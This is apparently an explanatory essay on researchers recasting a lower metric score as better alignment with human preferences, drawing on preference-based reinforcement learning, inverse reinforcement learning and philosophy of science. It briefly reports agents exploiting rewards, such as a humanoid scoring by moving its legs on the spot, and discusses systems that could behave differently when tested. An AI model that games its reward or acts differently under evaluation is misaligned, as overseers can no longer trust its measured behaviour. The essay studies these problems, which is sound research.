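# Explaining a lower score as better alignment with preferences after the fact

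## What it means to explain a lower score as better alignment

Researchers who build robots, game-playing agents and language models usually judge a new system by comparing its score with a baseline, the score of an earlier system or a simpler method. When the new system scores lower, they may argue that it is closer to what people want and that the score doesn't measure this. If they adopt this explanation only after seeing the result, it is a post hoc reinterpretation. The explanation is sometimes correct, but anyone with a disappointing score can offer it without evidence about what people want.

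In an invented example, delivery robot A brings a parcel down a corridor in 40 seconds and passes people at a distance of 0.3 metres. Robot B takes 48 seconds and passes them at 0.5 metres. B's makers had planned to judge it by delivery time, so B has a metric shortfall, meaning a result below the baseline on the measure they had chosen. In their write-up, they call B "more aligned" with human preferences, but they did not ask the people in the corridor or the people waiting for parcels what they preferred.

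"Aligned" here means only that B's behaviour is closer than A's to what some stated group of people prefer. In AI safety the word often covers much more, such as whether a system's goals are safe or ethical, and a wider berth in a corridor doesn't show whether they are.

### The missing premise

Set out in steps, the makers' argument runs:

1. B scores lower than A on delivery time.
2. Delivery time is an imperfect measure of what people want from a delivery robot.
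3. Therefore B is closer to what people want.

Steps 1 and 2 are both true, and step 3 does not follow from them. If a measure is imperfect, the score and the preference can come apart, but they can do so in either direction. Imagine a third robot that takes 48 seconds because it stops and spins at every doorway. It satisfies steps 1 and 2 exactly as well as B does. (For any behaviour at all, one can write down some reward that favours it.)

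The argument lacks the premise that the relevant people prefer B when shown both robots, and establishing it requires a measurement. With that premise, the conclusion follows directly. It would follow just as well if B had been the faster robot, so the lower score adds no support.

Without the measurement, several explanations could account for B's 48 seconds. B may have learned to give people room, which is the preference gain its makers claim. It may be a worse robot that drives slowly everywhere and steers wide because it steers badly. It may have another defect, such as a sensor that underestimates distances, so that it brakes early near people and chairs alike. The gap may be due to chance, for example if the makers timed five trips per robot and B met a crowd on two of them. The metric may also be a poor choice. If the clock runs until somebody opens the door, part of the eight-second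 gap has nothing to do with driving, though that would not make B the preferred robot either.

Some of these explanations can be true together, but they lead to different predictions. If B has a faulty sensor, it should also give furniture a wider berth. If the gap is due to chance, it should shrink over more trips. If B matches people's preferences better, people who watch both robots should pick B.

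### How a machine learns from preferences

The claim arises most naturally in work that trains machines on human judgments. In that work, a policy is the rule a robot or program uses to choose its next action from what it observes. A reward is a number attached to each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make the total reward, called the return, as large as possible. A metric is the number researchers use to judge the finished policy. Reward and metric are often the same formula, which causes some of the problems described below.

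Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with people's choices. A contractor watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell". A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The policy then trains on the reward model's output, produces new behaviour, and the contractors compare clips of that. The link between reward and choice is a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

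P(B preferred to A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_B) + exp(R_A))

R_A and R_B are the predicted rewards summed over clips A and B. If R_B is one point higher than R_A, the formula predicts that people will choose B about 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

For a simulated one-legged robot, the instructions told the contractors to favour the clip in which the robot's centre moved further right, and to break ties by height. Their labels therefore reflect how well they applied a rule as well as what they liked. Christiano and colleagues also changed the tasks' rewards where these included something a viewer could not see. They dropped the standard penalty for large torques, the turning forces at the joints, because it made the reward a bad stand-in for human preference.

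The same work includes a case where a low score on the usual measure would be what the trainers wanted. In the racing game Enduro, players normally try to pass other cars. The researchers used roughly 1,300 comparisons to train one agent to stay level with other cars instead, and it did so for a substantial part of each episode. Because they had chosen this goal before training, they had no shortfall in cars passed to explain away afterwards. The evidence that the agent met the goal is weaker, since the researchers gave the feedback themselves and offered videos as the result.

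### Two meanings of "ground truth"

In ordinary speech, the ground truth about a preference is what the people concerned actually prefer. In much of the technical literature, "ground truth" means a scripted reward, a formula that a programmer wrote for the task.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) built the second meaning into a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing methods, by using the same scripted reward to produce the "preferences" and define success. Its "teacher" is a short program that adds up the scripted reward for each of two clips and reports a preference for the one with the larger sum. The agent learns from these preferences without seeing the scripted reward. To grade the agent, Lee and colleagues divide its average return under the scripted reward by that of an agent trained directly on that reward (on the two manipulation tasks they count task successes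 instead).

They knew that people don't follow a formula this exactly, so they also wrote variants of the teacher that choose partly at random, give more weight to the end of a clip, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, declare ties, or flip one answer in ten. These variants change how closely the teacher's answers match the formula, which remains their basis.

In the delivery robot example, if the scripted reward is minus one point per second, an error-free simulated teacher always prefers A. The metric also ranks A higher, because the teacher's preferences and the score are both calculated from that reward. B therefore cannot score lower and be more preferred. A programmer could add a term for passing distance, which might make B win, but the programmer would have decided how many seconds a centimetre is worth. With either reward, the comparison doesn't test agreement with people.

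There are good reasons to use a scripted reward function instead of human answers. Lee and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms quickly, and waiting for a person to answer at each trial would have been too slow. No one can directly read a person's own reward function, but a scripted one allows exact scoring. To test whether an algorithm can recover a target hidden from it using few comparisons, researchers need to know the target themselves.

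The difficulty starts when results from simulated preferences are described as "alignment". Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, report better "policy alignment" with up to 63% fewer samples. They say that real human preferences would have been ideal but are hard to get, and they use simulated teachers and grade by the true reward, so their result shows faster agreement with a formula. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also use a scripted teacher in their main experiments and score by true return or task success. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) simulates several users with different tastes, each represented by a set of weights in a script. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found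 that fewer than half had tested their algorithms on people other than the authors.

Does the substitution matter in practice? Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, checked by giving each pair of clips to 50 people as well as to a script. They trained a simulated walking figure to stand, walk and run. Up to the last round of feedback, human and scripted labels gave nearly identical results. After it, the policies with human labels fell behind on the scripted reward, where 1.0 matches an agent trained on that reward directly:

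| Task | Human labels | Scripted labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that the crowd's policies scored lower because people struggle to tell better clips from worse once all of them look nearly right, so their labels stop guiding the policy. One could instead write that these policies are closer to human preference, since the labels came from humans. An example of the behaviour that the crowd's labels produced for "walk" favours the first explanation, because both feet leave the ground, which makes it a run. Still, the scripted reward graded every policy, so the scores alone cannot distinguish poor guidance from a preference gain.

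There is also evidence that formulas miss things people notice. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight participants rated clips of simulated robots and often gave different ratings to clips with similar scripted returns. Some of that variation is surely inconsistency, but some may reflect real preferences that the formula leaves out, so a claim like that of B's makers should be tested rather than dismissed. Kharyal and colleagues still evaluated their trained agents on the scripted reward.

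### Explanations that come after the result

Psychologists call one way of handling such explanations "hypothesising after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined this as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if one had held it beforehand. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) warned of the same practice in machine learning, and *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) adds that it can extend to the choice of performance metric. A team does something close to this when it plans to measure seconds and ends up writing about metres.

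If B's makers rewrite their introduction so that B appears to have been a project about comfortable passing distance all along, they are HARKing. They could instead write that they expected a faster robot, got a slower one, and now suspect that people will like the wider berth. *Does preregistration improve the credibility of research findings?* (2020) gives a term for this open version, "transparently hypothesising after the results are known". It is honest and a sensible way to arrive at the next experiment.

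Researchers disagree about how much harm the hidden version does. Kerr worried that it turns chance findings into theory. *Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that it makes false positives neither more frequent nor more harmful. The dispute matters less for the robots than it might seem. Readers of the candid paper learn when the makers thought of their explanation, but it contains the same four measurements as the rewritten paper, and none of them measures preference. Preregistration, a dated public record of predictions, measures and planned analysis made before researchers see the data, lets readers check the timing.

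### Five grades of evidence

Support for "people prefer B" can be anything from nothing to a proper test. It helps to sort it into five grades, weakest first.

1. The lower score alone. B took 48 seconds, which is a fact about time.
2. The authors' impression. The makers watched B and found it considerate. They also knew which robot was theirs.
3. Proxy features, such as clearance. B passes at 0.5 metres, and people may well care about that. How much they care, set against eight seconds, is still an assumption.
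4. The training labels, or a reward model fitted to them. If B trained on people's choices and the reward model rates it above A, then B has learned what its training rewarded. That may include the quirks of those particular raters and any errors in the model.
5. Independent preference measurement. People who neither supplied training labels nor know which robot is which judge the two afresh. The usual form is a blinded pairwise comparison, in which a rater sees both behaviours in random order, without their source, and says which is better. The result is a win rate: the share of comparisons that one system wins, with the treatment of ties stated.

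B's makers have grade 3, and a recent navigation study shows how far that can be from grade 5. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road robot on a mixture of task reward and a reward model fitted to 350 human comparisons. They first inferred alignment from the robot's paths, because it kept further from obstacles and moved more smoothly, which were reasons people had given for their choices during training. Then they ran a blinded comparison in which three annotators saw matched pairs of paths under neutral labels and either picked one or skipped the pair.

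With a small weight on the learned reward, a version trained on preferences alone kept an average clearance of 1.82 and won 33% of the annotators' choices. Another version, whose training also kept the learned reward small and smooth, had a clearance of 1.80 and won 68%. The version with the widest clearance, 1.99, won 67%, no better than the version with the smallest clearance. At a larger weight, clearance did roughly track preference, and the version that won most often, with 82%, also had the longest average path. It would rank last on path length alone, but it also reached the goal without a collision more often than the others.

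With three annotators, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between 33% and 68% is too large to attribute to having so few. Nayak and colleagues do not report whether these annotators had also labelled the training clips. If they had, the study is blinded but does not reach grade 5.

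## Why a lower score by itself does not show a preferred result

If B's makers can choose the preference after seeing how B behaves, there is a short mathematical proof that they can always find one that B satisfies. They can therefore excuse any result by citing a preference nobody has measured.

### A reward for every behaviour

Think of the corridor as a set of states (where the robot is, where the people are) with a choice of actions in each. Write s for a state, a for an action, and R(s, a) for the reward that the robot earns by taking action a in state s. A policy π assigns an action π(s) to every state. For any policy at all, define this reward:

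R(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

No policy can receive more than 1 per step, and π receives 1 at every step, so π is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use this reward as an example of a degenerate explanation, one that fits the behaviour perfectly but is uninformative. The robot that spins at every doorway is optimal under a reward for spinning there. For a policy that picks at random among several actions, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) similarly assigns a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take and −1 to the rest.

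B's makers claimed less than this. They said that B is better than A, which doesn't require B to be the best of all possible robots. To build a reward for that claim, count how often each robot does each thing. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the count as

d(s, a) = Σ γ^t · P(s_t = s, a_t = a), adding over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …

P(s_t = s, a_t = a) is the probability that at step t the robot is in state s and takes action a. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. So d is a long list of visit frequencies, one for each pair of state and action. The expected (average) return J is then

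J = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a), adding over all pairs, or d · R for short

J is linear in d. If a robot does something twice as often, that thing contributes twice as much to the return.

Let policy 1 have visit frequencies d1 and policy 2 have d2, and choose the reward R = d1 − d2. This pays for each action in proportion to how much more often policy 1 takes it. The difference in return is

J1 − J2 = (d1 − d2) · R = Σ (d1(s, a) − d2(s, a))²

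A sum of squares is positive unless every term is zero, so policy 1 ranks higher whenever the two lists differ. If R = d2 − d1 instead, policy 2 ranks higher by the same margin.

We can construct such a reward for the spinning robot, counting one step per second and ignoring discounting. Robot A and the spinning robot both drive for 40 seconds, but the spinning robot also spins for 8. Subtracting A's times from the spinning robot's gives a reward per second of 0 for driving and 8 for spinning. The spinning robot earns 64 points and A earns none.

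The proof works only if the two lists differ. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes two policies that act differently only in a state that neither ever reaches, and no reward of this kind can rank one above the other. But a shortfall in delivery time guarantees that the lists differ, because delivery time is itself a return, at minus one point per second, and two robots with identical lists would have identical times. Whenever B falls short on a measure that is a return, some other reward ranks B above A.

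This freedom is limited once people rank several policies. Imagine a robot that tosses a coin each morning and drives like A or like B all day. Its visit frequencies lie halfway between theirs, so its return does too, and no reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank it below both. People might well rank it below both, because they would never know whether it was going to drive like A or B. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some orderings of policies fit no such reward. Someone can therefore be wrong about the reward behind their rankings only if they rank more than a single pair.

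No observation could falsify the claim "there is some preference under which B is better than A", because it is true of any two robots that behave differently. If B's makers never say which preference they mean, or whose, this is all they have claimed. A claim such as "most people who use this corridor would choose B over A" is falsifiable, and it may be true.

### Reading a preference off behaviour

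Could the makers work backwards, from the way B drives to what it is driving for? Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of that problem, usually with a human in the robot's place: given an agent's behaviour, find the reward it is pursuing. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. They found that the set is large, and called this "degeneracy". Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal under R exactly when, for every action a,

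(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

P_π is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, and P_a is the same table when the agent takes action a. I is the identity matrix. (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R gives the total discounted reward that the policy collects from each starting state. The inequality therefore means that switching to another action for one step would not raise the expected return in any state. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequality, because both sides are then zero. Under that reward, A, B and the spinning robot are equally good.

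Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. They offered this as a heuristic, and it selects one reward without showing that the others are wrong.

More observation helps with part of the problem. Amin and Singh point out that some ambiguity is harmless, since adding a constant to every reward or changing its units never alters what an agent should do. Watching the agent in well-chosen further environments can distinguish two rewards that fit the same behaviour but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved a similar result for agents that choose with a known amount of randomness. An observer can recover the reward up to a constant from such an agent's behaviour under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different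 environments.

Recent work still has to add assumptions of this sort. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) infer rewards from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper limit on how far they fall short of the best possible return. Each added demonstrator either shrinks the set of candidate rewards or leaves it unchanged. No number of demonstrators can rule out the constant reward, so they need extra rules to exclude it.

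This method also does not fit what B's makers want to know. The demonstrator is normally the person whose preferences matter, but here it would be the robot. Even a perfect inference from B's driving would recover a reward that B's driving maximises, and the people in the corridor might want something else.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Most of these methods assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, or that someone knows how bad it is at doing so. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a function that turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it. Observing the policy can't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that turns it into π. One such planner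 produces π whatever reward it receives.

The disagreement about B is over how to split its behaviour into competence and values. Its makers see a competent robot that values clearance, while a critic sees an incompetent robot that values speed. Both descriptions are consistent with B's time of 48 seconds and clearance of 0.5 metres.

The usual advice would be to take the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to produce π, so no such pair can be much shorter than π itself. But a programmer who has π can build three useless pairs with very little extra code:

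- a planner that always outputs π, with a reward of zero
- a planner that takes whichever action pays most right now, with the reward of 1 for whatever π does
- a planner that takes whichever action pays least right now, with that same reward made negative

These pairs are about as short as a fitting pair can be. A realistic account of a person has to be longer because it must include details such as how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the shortest explanation would therefore rule out the realistic one.

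Simplicity can't even distinguish a preference from its opposite. If a planner and a reward fit the behaviour, reversing both gives the same behaviour and adds only two minus signs to the description. B could be a robot that wants to keep its distance and does so well, or one that wants to brush against people and fails as completely as possible.

One weakness of this argument is that program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic pair is the single character "0". The proofs therefore assume a "reasonable" language, a term with no settled definition. Another weakness is that Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account is complex, though they support this with examples from psychology. They also sketch a proof that the useless pairs still rank near the top when slow programs are penalised as well as long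 ones.

In their poker example, Alice holds a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect her hand to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite motives produce the same call. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would help tell them apart, but only for someone who already assumes a good deal about how people act on what they want.

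People regularly infer one another's preferences, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which preferences are likely and what counts as a sensible choice, which they could not have learned from observation alone. A blinded comparison of A and B needs such an assumption too. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains that inferring reward from behaviour always requires a model of how the two are related, and that the standard models assume behaviour is the best choice plus some noise. This is a fairly mild assumption about a person who watches two short clips and picks one, but applying it to B's steering would presuppose what B's makers need to show. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly warn economists who infer preferences from choices that someone who misses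 an achievable goal did not necessarily want to miss it.

### What behavioural tests leave open

A newer result concerns alignment in the broader sense, as a lasting property that governs what a system does in every situation. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, makes three assumptions:

1. Evaluators observe the system in only a finite set of interactions.
2. The system can adjust its behaviour to some cue that is correlated with being under test.
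3. At least two hypotheses about the system agree on everything in the tested set and disagree outside it.

So no test confined to those interactions can show which of the two hypotheses is true. This follows mainly from the third assumption, because two systems that behave identically throughout a test produce identical data.

A simulation by Santos-Grueiro illustrates how easy the assumptions are to satisfy. Two agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava, and in the test layouts guardrails always surround the bridge. One agent avoids lava everywhere, while the other takes a risky shortcut when guardrails are scarce. In 100,000 test runs each, the careful agent failed 0.009% of the time and the other 0.008%. In layouts where guardrails appeared only half the time, the careful agent failed in 0.024% of runs and the other in 48%.

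Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that behavioural tests are useless, or that a system which passes them must be deceiving anyone. Evidence from inside the system, such as a network's internal activity, might distinguish between hypotheses that fit its behaviour equally well. The result does limit what people can claim when they call B "aligned". If they watch both robots in one corridor and choose B, they have shown that they prefer B's behaviour there, but not how B behaves in a hospital ward or during a fire alarm. The theorem does not apply to the claim that they prefer B's behaviour in the corridor, because that claim concerns only behaviour that raters can see.

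### A version of the claim that could be wrong

To turn the narrower claim into something testable, the makers have to say what people would give up for what. The simplest assumption is that people value time and distance linearly, so that each extra second costs the same and each extra centimetre of clearance is worth the same. B costs 8 more seconds than A and provides 0.2 more metres. People who value things this way prefer B only if

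value of one metre of clearance > 8 seconds / 0.2 metres = 40 seconds

Ten centimetres of extra room must therefore be worth more than four seconds of waiting. The reward in the earlier proof could fit anything because it had one adjustable number for every pair of state and action. This version has only one adjustable number in total, and each choice people make narrows the range of values it can take.

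If a metre is worth more than 40 seconds, people should also choose a hypothetical robot that passes at 0.4 metres and takes 43 seconds over A, because it passes a tenth of a metre farther away and takes only 3 seconds longer. Suppose they choose B over A but A over this new robot. Then a metre would have to be worth both more than 40 seconds and less than 30, so the linear assumption would be wrong. It may well be wrong, since going from 0.3 to 0.5 metres could matter a great deal to someone on foot, while going from 2.3 to 2.5 metres hardly matters to anyone. The makers could then propose a curve instead of a straight line, provided they test the curve on new choices as well.

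### How far the evidence moves the odds

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a belief:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability that people prefer B, then learns that B is 8 seconds slower. If B is equally likely to be that much slower whether or not people prefer it, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

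The ratio may be below 1, since people dislike waiting and slow robots may be less popular on the whole. If a shortfall of this size occurs in 30% of robots that people prefer to the baseline and 60% of those they don't, the ratio is one half, and the probability falls to about 11%. B's makers would need a reason to think that preferred robots are slow more often than others, and they can't get that reason from the score.

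Now suppose that 20 raters compare the robots blind and 15 choose B. Let the hypothesis that people prefer B predict that each rater picks B with probability 60%, and let its rival predict 40%. Each vote for B then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for A divides them by 1.5. Fifteen votes one way and five the other leave ten factors of 1.5:

likelihood ratio = 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

The odds rise from 1:4 to about 14:1, and the probability rises from 20% to about 94%. If only 8 of the 20 had chosen B, the same calculation would have lowered the probability to about 5%.

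These figures depend on the two predictions. If they are 55% and 45% instead of 60% and 40%, the ratio for the same 15 votes is about 7, and the probability reaches only 65%. The calculation also assumes the raters are independent, which depends on how the makers recruit the raters and what they show them. Even so, the votes can change the reader's belief substantially in either direction.

### Explanations that rescue a hypothesis

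Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. But he admitted in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that a defender can always escape a refutation by adding a hypothesis ad hoc, for that purpose alone, or by changing a definition. *Popper vs Conventionalism* (2017) reproduces the passage. After timing the trips, B's makers changed the definition of "better" from "faster" to "closer to what people want".

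In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) argues that such a rescue is always available but lowers the theory's scientific standing. His example of a theory that fits too much is Alfred Adler's psychology. One man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Popper came to see this ability to explain everything as a weakness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he still accepted revisions to a theory that had failed a test, so long as they aimed at new predictions that could fail.

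Imre Lakatos judged theories by their new predictions. In *Science and pseudoscience*, a 1973 talk, he observes that scientists routinely invent hypotheses to protect a theory from awkward facts, and he doesn't blame them for it. He asks whether the theory goes on to predict facts that nobody expected, as Newton's did with the return of Halley's comet. He contrasts this with Marxists who explained each failed prediction after the event. In the text excerpted as *Science as Successful Prediction*, he requires a new theory to have "corroborated excess empirical content" over the old one, which means it must predict something further and some of that must turn out true. An explanation of B's 48 seconds that implies nothing beyond the 48 seconds has no excess content.

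Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a claim gains support from passing a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. B's makers gave their robot an easy test. They would have called B better on speed if it had been faster, and they called it better aligned because it was slower, so B was going to pass whatever people preferred. Asking 20 blinded raters is a much harder test. If each rater had only a 40% chance of picking B, 15 or more would pick it in about one of every 600 such tests. If they chose at random, this would happen about 2% of the time.

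None of these philosophers rules out an explanation simply because someone thought of it late. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier attributed this to an unidentified planet and calculated where it should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, but observers never found it. Le Verrier devised both explanations after the oddities were known, but astronomers could test them by looking for the planets where he predicted they would be.

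B's makers can likewise predict that blinded raters will choose B, or that people will prefer the 43-second robot to A, and then test the prediction. They can also test whether B is slow because it gives people room. If it is, it should match A's time in an empty corridor. A match would show why B is slow, though people might still think the extra room isn't worth the wait.

A shortfall can also support the claim if the makers predicted its size from a measured preference. Suppose that before training B, they asked people in the corridor to choose between pairs of passes and found that they valued a metre of clearance at about 60 seconds. The makers then announced that B would pass 0.2 metres wider and take about 8 seconds longer. At that rate people would accept up to 12 extra seconds, so a time of 48 seconds would be within the limit and match the announcement. If B had taken 70 seconds,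 the same survey would have counted against the claim.

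## Checking the claim in robotics and game-playing agents

Published papers seldom state the argument as bluntly as robot B's makers do. A paper may report a lower score in one place and call the behaviour natural or aligned in another, and readers have to find out who made that judgement. One humanoid robot described below ran slower than its rival but won a vote of outsiders. In several other cases, there was no real shortfall, the authors judged their own agent, or their way of counting votes and picking runs hid part of the result.

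### Reading a low score as a training failure

Christiano and colleagues saw lower scores from agents trained on human feedback early on, and did not attribute them to better alignment with preferences. They trained some agents on seven Atari games with 5,500 comparisons from contractors, and others with comparisons from a scripted teacher. On most games, the agents trained on human labels scored about the same as those trained on scripted labels or slightly lower. They often did only as well as agents trained on 40% fewer scripted labels.

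The researchers suggested that the agents trained on contractors' labels scored lower because contractors had made mistakes, because different contractors working on the same run had disagreed, or because people had worked at uneven speeds, so that too many labels covered the same few situations. In Q*bert, where the agent trained on human labels never learned to clear the first level, they suspected that the short clips were too confusing to judge. They could have written instead that the agents trained on contractors' labels played the way people like.

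Christiano and colleagues also offered these explanations after seeing the results, and only as possibilities, but they are easy to test. Contractors could label some clips twice to show how often they contradict themselves, and the dates on the labels would show whether the labels were bunched together. Chance could also explain the results, because each human-labelled result came from a single run, while the scripted results were averages over three. The researchers' evidence about preference itself was the training labels, which are grade 4 at most, and they claimed nothing more.

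Human judgements that depart from a formula can raise the score as well as lower it. For a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, contractors were told to favour clips in which it stood upright, and it scored well above the version trained on scripted labels. In Enduro, contractors rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and their agent beat one trained directly on the game's reward.

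One of their failures could easily have been mistaken for a human preference for cooperative play. They trained some Pong agents with a reward model that saw comparisons only from the start of training. Some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies. The labels in this experiment came from the script, so nobody's liking for long rallies could have produced this behavior. The reward model had captured only part of the reward. An agent trained on human labels can fail in the same way, but then there is no script to rule out human preference as the cause.

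Having few labels also lowers scores by itself. In *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated two-legged "cheetah" to run. An agent trained directly on the scripted reward scored 812 on average. With only 100 comparisons from a script, their own method scored 653, about 20% less, and an older method scored 521. Because a script made the comparisons, none of the 159-point gap between 812 and 653 can reflect better alignment with preferences. If an agent trained on 100 human comparisons fell short by a similar amount, the small number of labels would be enough to explain it.

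### Who decides that a gait looks natural

Hu and colleagues trained a cheetah on 100 human comparisons that they made themselves. They report that it moved more naturally than a cheetah trained on scripted preferences, which was more aggressive and sometimes rolled over. They also found a fault in the script. Its formula rewards only forward speed, so it ranked a clip of the cheetah lying down while moving forward above a clip of it standing still. Most people who wanted the cheetah to run would choose the clip of it standing.

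That example is good evidence that the metric leaves out posture, which is step 2 in the argument of B's makers. The claim that the trained cheetah is more natural reaches only grade 2. The researchers picked the clips they liked, trained an agent on their picks, and liked the result. This suggests that the training captured their taste, but outsiders might have a different one. Hu and colleagues also don't report how much slower the natural gait was. They could have reached grade 3 with little extra work by counting how often each cheetah rolled over in a hundred runs.

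*Quadrupedal Spine Control Strategies* (2025) asked 50 outsiders on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to watch 18 videos of a four-legged robot and vote on which ways of moving looked most and least natural. The researchers excluded one person who repeatedly chose the same gait as both most and least natural. Voters ranked two of the four strategies for moving the robot's spine above a rigid-spine baseline and two below it. A strategy based on the spine's stiffness ranked fourth overall but first when the robot trotted, so votes on the trot alone would have misrepresented its overall ranking.

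*The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025) found no clear preference for a personalised gait, although one would expect people to like their own gait best. In this pilot study, people wore a robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame that moves the wearer's legs, and tried three walking patterns, one of them tailored to the individual. If the patterns were equally popular, differences at least as large as those observed would arise about 12% of the time. The researchers suggest that wearers may not notice fine differences in gait, and that the machine's rigid guidance may matter more to them. Without asking the wearers, the designers could have gone on assuming that people clearly preferred the personalised gait. They may still like it a little better, since a pilot can easily miss a modest preference.

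*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) provides the best example of a slower robot that people preferred. Its system prompts the language model GPT-4 to write a reward function as code, trains a robot on it, then gives GPT-4 the training statistics and prompts it for a better version. For a simulated humanoid, the measure of success was forward speed. In one experiment, a person replaced the statistics with everyday comments on how the robot ran, to encourage a quality such as a natural gait, which is hard to write as a formula.

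The humanoid trained with these comments ran 26% slower than the original (5.58 against 7.53), which Ma and colleagues call "a bit slower". They then showed videos of the two robots, in random order, to 20 students who had no part in the research, and 15 preferred the slower one.

This premise, which robot B's makers lack, reaches grade 5. The researchers had also set out to improve the gait before they saw any loss of speed. The result of 15 votes out of 20 is the same as in the invented vote on robot B, and just as unlikely to be due to chance.

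All 20 students saw the same two videos, so their votes are good evidence about those two runs but weaker evidence about the method. Another person's comments, or another round of training, might produce a gait that people like less. To find out, the researchers would need to train several robots each way rather than show the same videos to more students.

The vote also doesn't show why people preferred the slower robot. Ma and colleagues describe its gait as safer and more stable, but this is their own impression (grade 2), which they could have tested by counting falls. The better gait may not have required the loss of speed, either. The usual procedure tries 16 reward functions in each round, but the version with human comments tried only one. With a wider search, they might have found a faster robot that people liked just as much.

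### Inferring a preference from what the agent does

Researchers can also look for evidence in the behaviour itself, as *PhySA* (2026) does to explain a lower return. At the same point in training, a humanoid trained with Eureka's method earned 879 points per episode, and one trained with the new PhySA method earned 322. To see what the Eureka humanoid was doing, the researchers tested later versions of it in 150 episodes. It moved its legs on the spot and finished less than three millimetres from where it had started. The reward gave five points for every step on which the robot stayed in a healthy posture, so it could earn a high return without going anywhere.

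Distance covered is a proxy feature, grade 3, but a strong one for a robot that is supposed to walk. It shows convincingly that the return was a poor measure of walking, but it doesn't explain most of the gap in points. The Eureka humanoid earned 4.73 points per step and the PhySA humanoid 4.37, a difference of about 0.36 that the researchers attribute mainly to the effort of real movement. Over the 74 steps of an average PhySA episode, that accounts for about 27 points of the 557-point gap. The rest is due to the Eureka humanoid's longer episodes, which averaged 186 steps. The PhySA humanoid presumably lost its balance sooner. It was moving as intended, and the metric was faulty, but much of its shortfall may also have been due to a lack of skill.

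Inferring what people want from an agent's behaviour is harder when the task has no such obvious goal. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon and fights monsters, accompanied by a pet. The preferences came from a language model, Llama 2, which read pairs of the game's short messages, such as one reporting that a door has opened, and chose the more promising message in each pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it to train the agents.

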